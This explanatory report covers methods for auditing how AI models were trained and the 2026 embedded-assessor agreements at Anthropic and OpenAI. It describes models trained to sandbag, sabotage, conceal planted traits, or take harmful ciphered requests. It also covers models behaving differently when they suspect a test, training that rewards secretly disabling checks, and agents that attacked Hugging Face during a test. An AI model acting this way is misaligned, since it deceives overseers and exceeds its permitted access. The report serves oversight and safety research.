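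**Manipulated answers.** Goyal and colleagues scored the other two tasks by AUROC. For lies, this is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Given only a classifier's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details of the input that later layers discard, which helps show that a response belongs to a different input.

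In the lie-detection experiment, the language models answered questions about whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 example conversations but no internal layer, the probe scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 examples and one layer. With 3,000 examples and one layer, it scored 0.98. Whether more examples could make up for the missing layers depended on the model, and on Mistral's model they did.

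These scores fell sharply on kinds of lie that were absent from the probes' training data. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, and the probes did no better than guessing (0.49 on Meta's Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model). More training examples usually made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and in the pressure setting so did access to internal layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned features peculiar to lies told on instruction. The drop matters more to a safety auditor than the high scores, because there are no labelled examples of a deception that has not yet been discovered.

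Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times with different seeds. Their charts of how one resource trades for another plot only each combination's best run, chosen by its score on the test data. This favours combinations whose scores vary most between seeds. Other charts in the paper show averages.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can be "fungible", so a company that refuses one might offer more of another. But Charnock and colleagues argue that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes, since a backdoor (bad behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off) is very hard to find from outside even with full documentation. The experiments suggest that each side is right about different questions. More queries help when the evidence is already in the model's answers and the auditor needs a larger sample. For example, an auditor could check a claimed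 refusal rate like VibeThinker's 9.9% well enough with black-box access. Extra queries are a poor substitute for other kinds of access when the answers don't contain the evidence, as with a trait the model shows only in rare circumstances.

### Games with a planted trait

In an auditing game, one team fine-tunes a model to have a secret trait and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal this aim. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim. Goyal and colleagues report that having the weights and the training data led to success, while the team limited to the API, the interface customers use, failed.

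This result suggests that deeper access helps auditors, and it is often cited as evidence for that, but only one team had API access alone, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game on sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four auditors received five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their activations. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and accused all three harmless models.

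The opposing team trained its sandbagging models, which deliberately underperformed, to imitate a weaker model's answers so that their mistakes looked natural. It also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these habits set off the auditors' activation probes.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the auditors now caught the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by calling all five sandbaggers. Fine-tuning access was therefore more useful for finding out what a model can do than for proving that it had hidden something.

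A newer method, from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), also relies on this right. It trains a restricted part of a model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor does not know its trigger. The results come from controlled settings, and nobody has yet properly compared the method with other auditing tools.

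Auditors did much better in an auditing game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with these three and two harmless models. One researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly.

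The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when it summarized thousands of them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An outside auditor who receives only a company's summary of its tests could miss a fault that the full transcripts would reveal.

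This game was easier than the British one because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The auditor was also an insider who normally does this job at Anthropic, and the agent used the company's testing system. The models sabotaged mainly Anthropic's internal work, so someone unfamiliar with that work would have had trouble writing tests that triggered the sabotage.

### Automated auditors and 56 models

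Auditing games with human teams are expensive, and nobody can play the same game twice. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with hidden traits and used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for the traits. They trained each of 14 traits, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned the trait from conversations that showed it, and two from documents that described it. The researchers also trained every version not to admit to the trait, using a weaker method for half the versions and a stronger one for the rest.

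The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended when the agent had written 25,000 tokens. The agent then made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them required access to the model's internals. One supplied the first words of the model's answer, another had the model write the user's next message, and the third gave it plain text to continue. In each case, a second AI model produced a wide variety of prompts. An ordinary chat window offers none of these options, so even an auditor with black-box access may need a company's help to use the most effective methods.

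Tools that read or changed activations helped only on some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they made the agent perform slightly worse. One tool meant to make models more honest lowered overall success to 22.3%, because it led models to confess to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

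None of the agent's tools gave it the training data, which some of the successful teams in the game run by Marks and colleagues had, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict. A more capable agent might also make better use of activations. The success rates are generous, since a real auditor could not submit ten guesses and count one hit as a success. Every model had a planted trait, so the study did not test how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

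### Training data, the earlier model and the compute total

Two other studies gave auditors evidence about the fine-tuning itself. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied a setting where a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. The company is the auditor and checks whether a customer has secretly removed the model's safety training. The researchers prepared eight such attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. In most of the attacks, every training example looked innocent on its own. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each fine-tuned model 20 times with each set of tools.

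| What the agent could use | AUROC | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| The training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Questions and training data | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Questions, training data, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 0.865 | 47.7% |
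| All of these, with automatic summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Training data was the most useful single source because it showed the agent what to ask. In one attack, the customer had taught the model a cipher, and the model gave harmful answers only to requests written in it. The agent would have had no reason to try the cipher without the training data. It worked out the cipher from three training examples, asked in cipher how to make a bomb, and got an answer.

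More effort also helped. When the agent had questions and training data, a single audit caught 5.6% of attacks without any false alarms. When another agent reviewed the findings of ten such audits before deciding, the rate rose to 49.4%.

The percentages are rough because each set of tools was used in 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one mistaken audit. Some of the agent's suspicions about harmless fine-tunes were also justified, because training on ordinary data had weakened the models' refusals, as it did in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues.

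Asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning was almost useless on its own, but comparing activations can be very informative. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

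average difference = mean over all texts of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They then listed the words that this difference made most likely. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added the difference back into the model as it generated text, the output resembled the model's training data.

An agent with information from the models' activations identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models after asking five questions, and in 82% without asking any. The best agent without the activations reached only 39%, even with 50 questions.

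These findings suggest that a company should give auditors of its safety fine-tuning the training examples and the starting checkpoint. Auditors could also use the examples to check how closely the training resembled the tests, which made a large difference in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues.

A compute total would hardly have helped in any of these experiments. For half of the AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the trait with 6,000 conversations, so teaching flattery took roughly as much compute as teaching a secret political loyalty. The amount is also too small to show up in a rounded total. If a conversation averages 2,000 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,000 of them with LoRA takes about 2.4 H100-hours, or 0.03% of the 7,300 GPU-hours reported for the final post-training of Tülu 3's larger model. A log of all runs would be much more useful,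 because each entry could lead the auditor to a dataset.

### Planted traits and natural ones

A planted trait may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in a large and varied training programme. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection to their own models, and the results of Minder and colleagues give it considerable support. Mixing one ordinary text into the training for every ten about the planted subject made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising only the broad topic. General chat training left little or no trace. Safety examples made up only 12% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, so comparing activations would probably reveal much less about a company's safety training than one would expect from the 91% figure.

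Planting can also make a trait harder to find. Taylor and colleagues let one team train its models to fool the other, as a dishonest developer might, whereas sandbagging that arose by accident might be visible in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours in test models. The agent also found a trait in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, a tendency for some conversations to drift into blissful spiritual talk.

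Because the bias can go either way, the success rates do not predict how often auditors would find a real fault in a company's model. The average success rate in AuditBench ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Even the ranking of tools is uncertain, because some tools that helped with one kind of model made results worse with another.

The value of training data probably also depends on how a trait arises. Egler and colleagues had the least success with an attack whose training data consisted only of number sequences written by a misaligned model. Reinforcement learning poses a related difficulty because it can produce behaviour that no training document describes. An auditor would then need the grader's instructions and a sample of the answers it rewarded.

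### Models that recognise a test

In the anti-scheming study, OpenAI's o3 took fewer covert actions when its written reasoning mentioned a possible test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed such remarks, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted them.

Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of the cases where the model suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while its activations suggested an unspoken suspicion 6.5% of the time.

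Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need access to activations, the right to fine-tune, and any tool the company itself uses to make a model less aware of tests. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies and would benefit from this access. But its argument is sound on one important point, because researchers could measure the effect in o3 only by editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

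Access to activations would not completely solve the problem. A probe for test awareness could fail on unfamiliar cases, as the lie detectors did, or react to harmless habits, as the probes in the British game did. The auditing games also provide little evidence of how well auditors would handle models that recognise tests, because most of the models in them were not trained to do so. One of Anthropic's saboteur models did consider whether a request was a trap, and it correctly refused to release a model without authorisation. An auditor who saw only that refusal would have counted it in the model's favour, but the model had explicitly written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage the company.

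Auditors have another reason to ask for training data: unlike the model's behavior, it does not change if the model detects a test. They would still need some assurance that the company had given them the data it used in training.

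## Audits inside AI companies

A private auditor has no general right to see an AI company's training data, so it depends on what the company agrees to show. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to some of its internal material. The agreements differ in how much of a model's post-training the assessors can see and in who decides what they publish.

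### What auditors have asked for

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of leading models. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine the company as a whole. The paper proposes this as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

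AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. An auditor would need something close to AAL-4 to be sure that a company had handed over its real training data.

The paper also sets conditions for independence. Auditors should choose their own measures, disclose their financial ties to the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A company may correct factual errors in a report but should not influence its conclusions. Findings should lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the non-profit research lab Transluce contributed to the paper, and all three have since agreed to assess OpenAI. These organisations know the work well, but they benefit from a standard that calls for deep access.

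METR asked for more specific access in an October 2026 proposal on assessing alignment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. This would include the company's training code and simulation tools. With the training code and enough compute, an auditor could in principle repeat part of a training run.

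METR had made a related request in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse their training data. The experts would try to trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training.

### Two assessments that left training out

Evaluators have often had to trust a company's account of training. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about the pressures the model faced during training.

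METR tried a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures.

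METR's summary of what the companies supplied does not mention training data or records of training runs. The assessment could therefore show what the models might do, but it could provide little evidence about which part of their training caused it.

The companies could not veto the report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. Until they approved the use of their information, they could leave the project without an announcement. They could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

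The second assessment concerned a single incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

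The researchers had about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the model that had done most of the hacking because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

The return visits greatly improved the evidence. The team first had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196 records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in the final set sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. A company has a reason to provide missing evidence when the auditor can state publicly that it is missing.

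The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose during training, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The inquiry established much of what the agents did, but it left open the question about causes that METR had raised in its July proposal, published the day before the first visit.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a separate internal investigation. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

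### Employee-level access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

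METR belongs to the highest of three tiers of evaluator:

- At the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.
- METR, so far alone in the top tier, can also publish without permission and has access close to that of an employee.

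Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can describe what it removed in general terms and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. By Brundage and colleagues' criteria, this arrangement probably comes closer to AAL-2 than any other in 2026, because the assessors can look around the company instead of waiting for selected documents.

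In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size and wording of a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR its broadest access five months later. This is only one company, but it shows that an evaluator can publish an unfavourable review without losing access.

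### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Examples include checkpoints, source code and training data. Each organisation's access depends on its agreement.

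The table compares these agreements with the earlier engagements.

| Engagement | Assessors and time | Evidence about training | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | February–March 2026 | None mentioned in METR's summary | Companies could redact or withdraw, but not veto |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI | Three people, six days | Origins of the behaviour out of scope | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
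| METR, Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Access comparable to Anthropic's risk teams | No prior approval, limited redactions |
| Apollo, OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected checkpoints, data and records of interventions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR, OpenAI | Length not announced | Checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from one run | After OpenAI's redactions |
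| Transluce, OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Alignment tests and transcripts from training | Transluce writes the report, but with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, OpenAI | Length not announced | Internal activity of models during training runs | Some findings, with OpenAI as the main audience |

Goodfire's researchers will be closest to OpenAI's training because they will help monitor and debug it. This work could make the models safer, but it is hard to call it an audit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi says it looks much like a contract job for OpenAI. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

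### Whether training rewarded subversion

Apollo will test four claims about subversion, which is when a model covertly acts against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive for it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The first claim applies most directly to post-training. Suppose a model attempts a programming task ten times during reinforcement learning. Eight honest attempts each score 0.5, and two that secretly disable a check each score 1, so the average is 0.6. Many training methods make an attempt more likely the further its score is above the group average. They would reinforce the two dishonest attempts, which are 0.4 above average, and discourage the eight honest ones, which are 0.1 below. The developer may never have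 intended this, and its written description of the task might look harmless.

To find such a case, an auditor needs the attempts, their scores and a way of recognising the dishonest ones. Testing only the finished model may not be enough. An Apollo Research essay, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it is careful about when it misbehaves and nobody can follow its reasoning. A model still learning to fake compliance during training would probably write some of that reasoning down, so an earlier checkpoint might contain evidence that is hidden in the final one. The essay puts the chance of this pattern at somewhat more than half. This estimate concerns models nobody has yet observed, but it is high enough to make earlier checkpoints worth examining.

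The essay divides the work into three kinds of assessment:

| Assessment | What the auditor examines | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Copies of the model saved during training | Warning signs that later disappeared |
| Data inspection | Fine-tuning examples, training tasks, graders and the model's outputs | Whether training rewarded the behaviour |
| Process review | What the developer noticed during the run and what it changed in response | How often the developer trained away a warning sign |

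OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers checkpoints, relevant training data and "training intervention records". No other published agreement covers all three.

The intervention records could be especially valuable. When a developer sees a model behave badly in a test, it may add training data or return to an earlier checkpoint. Each response can be sensible, but repeated attempts select for models that pass the test. Suppose a test catches a scheming model 80% of the time, and every revised version still schemes. Each version has a 20% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. A reader who sees only the successful test cannot tell whether it was the first attempt or the tenth, so the auditor needs to know how many versions failed.

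The same problem arises when a developer trains on the model's reasoning. The developer might notice an alarming remark and add examples of more acceptable reasoning. If this happens often enough, the model may learn to omit such remarks without changing its aims. Apollo acknowledges in its essay that nobody yet knows how much such intervention is acceptable. Even with complete records, Apollo may therefore be able to describe the pressure on the model but not judge whether it was too much.

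The terms also limit how firmly Apollo could confirm the claim. OpenAI will provide "selected" models and "relevant" data, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Apollo could disprove the claim by finding one task in which training rewarded subversion, but if it found none, that result would apply only to the tasks and checkpoints it saw. Its report will state which questions it could not assess.

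Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, on the anti-scheming study and more recently on research by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) into measuring whether models seek rewards. This experience should help Apollo ask good questions about reinforcement learning. However, Apollo will be assessing a company whose staff were recently its co-authors, and it may have helped develop some of the methods under discussion.

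### OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, model outputs from training and testing, and records from OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. Within the agreed limits, METR will decide what to look for and design its own experiments.

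This is a considerable improvement on the assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which depended partly on OpenAI's description of training. It also responds to a warning from METR (2026), issued after it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, that fewer signs of bad behaviour in future models could be a reason for more concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Without deep access to internal systems, tests just before release could not show whether this had happened. Outputs from the middle of training can show whether bad behaviour declined steadily or disappeared soon after the developer began to penalise its visible signs.

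How METR samples the outputs will affect what it can conclude. If it reads 10,000 outputs chosen at random and finds no subversion, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 in 10,000. In a run with 10 million outputs, that would allow for about 3,000 cases. Searching for suspicious words or unusually high scores would find some rare cases much faster, but would miss cases without these signs.

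OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the study is narrower than METR's October proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. The study covers one run, so it may not show whether OpenAI abandoned similar runs because the models behaved badly. A second METR study, on OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement about its scope.

### Tests used to judge post-training

Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment after post-training. It will look at how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it. A company may report its results accurately and still be wrong about a model because its tests miss important behaviour.

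Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce staff will have access to a few models and their raw reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe enough. They can also run some of their own tests.

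With these materials, Transluce could compare a test's results with the underlying transcripts. It could find, for example, that a grader marked a polite but false answer as honest. It could also look for kinds of deception that no test covers.

The agreement does not guarantee a record of how often OpenAI used each test while developing a model. Even a well-designed test becomes weaker evidence once its scores have guided training, as with VibeThinker's 200 requests. The transcripts might show some of this history.

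Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks, cover more models, and include information on how test results affect release decisions. This information could show whether a poor score ever stopped a release, which matters as much to a safety claim as the quality of the test.

### Tuning records and compute for retraining

None of the published terms guarantees an assessor a complete list of tuning runs with their settings and scores. The closest equivalent is Apollo's intervention records, which should show how OpenAI responded to problems during selected training runs. These records need not include pilot runs, unsuccessful settings or runs that ended without an intervention, so Apollo might see every important correction to the final run without learning how many other runs OpenAI had tried.

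METR may be able to find run logs at Anthropic, since its access resembles that of the company's risk assessment staff. But those staff may not have access to all the logs, and neither CNA nor UA.News mentions run logs in its account of the agreement. A public statement from METR on whether it can count the runs behind a safety result would be useful by itself and would reveal very little about Anthropic's methods.

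The published terms do not offer compute for repeating training to any assessor. OpenAI will give Apollo and Transluce compute for independent testing. METR can carry out elicitation experiments, which try to draw out behaviour that a model does not normally show. Such experiments sometimes include fine-tuning, but OpenAI does not promise this in its description.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a small training experiment. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free credits to query OpenAI's models in six days. At $2 an hour, $400,000 would rent 200,000 H100-hours, about 27 times what the final post-training runs of the larger Tülu 3 model took. But the credits could be spent only on queries, and retraining a private model also requires its weights, code and data.

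An auditor could test what caused a behaviour without repeating OpenAI's largest run. In its essay, Apollo suggests starting with two checkpoints from close together in training that behave very differently, and having the company share only the data used between them. If the company also provided training code and a little compute, the auditor could start from the earlier checkpoint and repeat that short stretch without the suspect data, using several seeds. This would give much stronger evidence about the cause than inspecting the data alone, and the work could stay on the company's computers.

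### Time, staff and funding

Even with broad access, a few people cannot read all of a leading company's records. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages. The agents also made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them. A future audit could reduce this risk by having models from different developers analyse the same records and by checking a random sample by hand.

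The six researchers at Anthropic have more time but must examine a whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the resident examiners who supervise large banks. He argues that banks have teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with new material. This is a good point about coverage, but a small team can still check one important claim thoroughly if the team chooses the claim and does not present the result as approval of the whole company.

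Hiring more people may be harder than raising the money to pay them. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

In engagements whose finances are public, direct payment is not the main threat to independence. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, though companies give it free access to their models. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace.

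Both organisations still depend on companies for access. Wijk and colleagues at METR write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A company can therefore influence an unpaid auditor without threatening it, because the auditor knows it must be invited back.

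### Who may speak and what may appear

OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo interviews. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if other employees approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that interviews help evaluators find what they have overlooked. She also said none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

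These limits matter for questions about tuning. A researcher may remember five abandoned runs that are missing from the records given to the auditor, while an approved spokesperson might not know about them. If an employee tells Apollo about the runs, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

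OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. It also says the industry has no standard for embedded assessments, and it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for the safety claims under review. Narrow access can be sensible if an audit has a narrow question. Transluce, for example, does not need to read every company message to find a flaw in a grader.

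Critics reply that Altman promised something much broader, and they are right. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The pilot is useful, but it does not change the earlier promise. thezvi welcomes the four assessments but notes that none addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An assessment of the whole company, which AAL-2 would require, would have to cover that.

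The dispute intensified after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, the stated reason involved inappropriate sharing of information during a collaboration with outsiders. All three had worked closely on the Hugging Face inquiry, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that fell well short of what Altman had promised.

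The public accounts do not show whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, other employees may become more cautious about speaking to assessors, as thezvi warns. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an embedded assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

Redaction raises a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the researchers paraphrased others. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how such restrictions affected their conclusions, but readers still have to trust the assessor's judgement of how much the missing evidence matters.

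Transluce faces a stricter limit because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. The committee could act on a serious problem before the public knew about it, but if it did nothing, outsiders might never learn that Transluce had found one.

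In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR evaluator complains that evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. A better rule would require the company to justify keeping a particular detail secret. Anthropic's short list of permitted redactions comes closer to that rule than OpenAI's broader right to remove non-public information.

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this material. Apollo's essay distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that a person could repeat in a sentence, such as an unusual training method. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers, but it has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect ideas that an assessor would remember.

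Outside organisations can also suffer security breaches. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes regular security tests and advice from outside experts. These risks are a reason to use company devices and secure offices, but they do not explain why OpenAI needs tighter control over interviews than Anthropic, which has similar secrets to protect.

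### Voluntary commitments and legal duties

OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, according to UA.News. An independent assessment can be anything from a six-week review of selected tests to long-term access across a company. Without agreed requirements for access and publication, two signatories could meet the same commitment with evidence of very different quality.

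California's SB 53 requires developers to report on outside evaluators' involvement, but a developer can comply by stating that there was none. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice does not define "appropriate" access. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control, which would undermine SB 53, the Code of Practice and New York's RAISE Act.

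Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors. It would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements and to protect researchers who audit in good faith. Accreditation could discourage companies from choosing the least demanding auditor. Accreditation alone would not give auditors access to training records, so a rule would also have to name those records.

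A court may obtain evidence that voluntary assessors cannot. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches discovery, the state could seek training logs and internal messages without OpenAI's agreement, though a judge might seal much of that material.

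## Technical proofs that a training run was done as claimed

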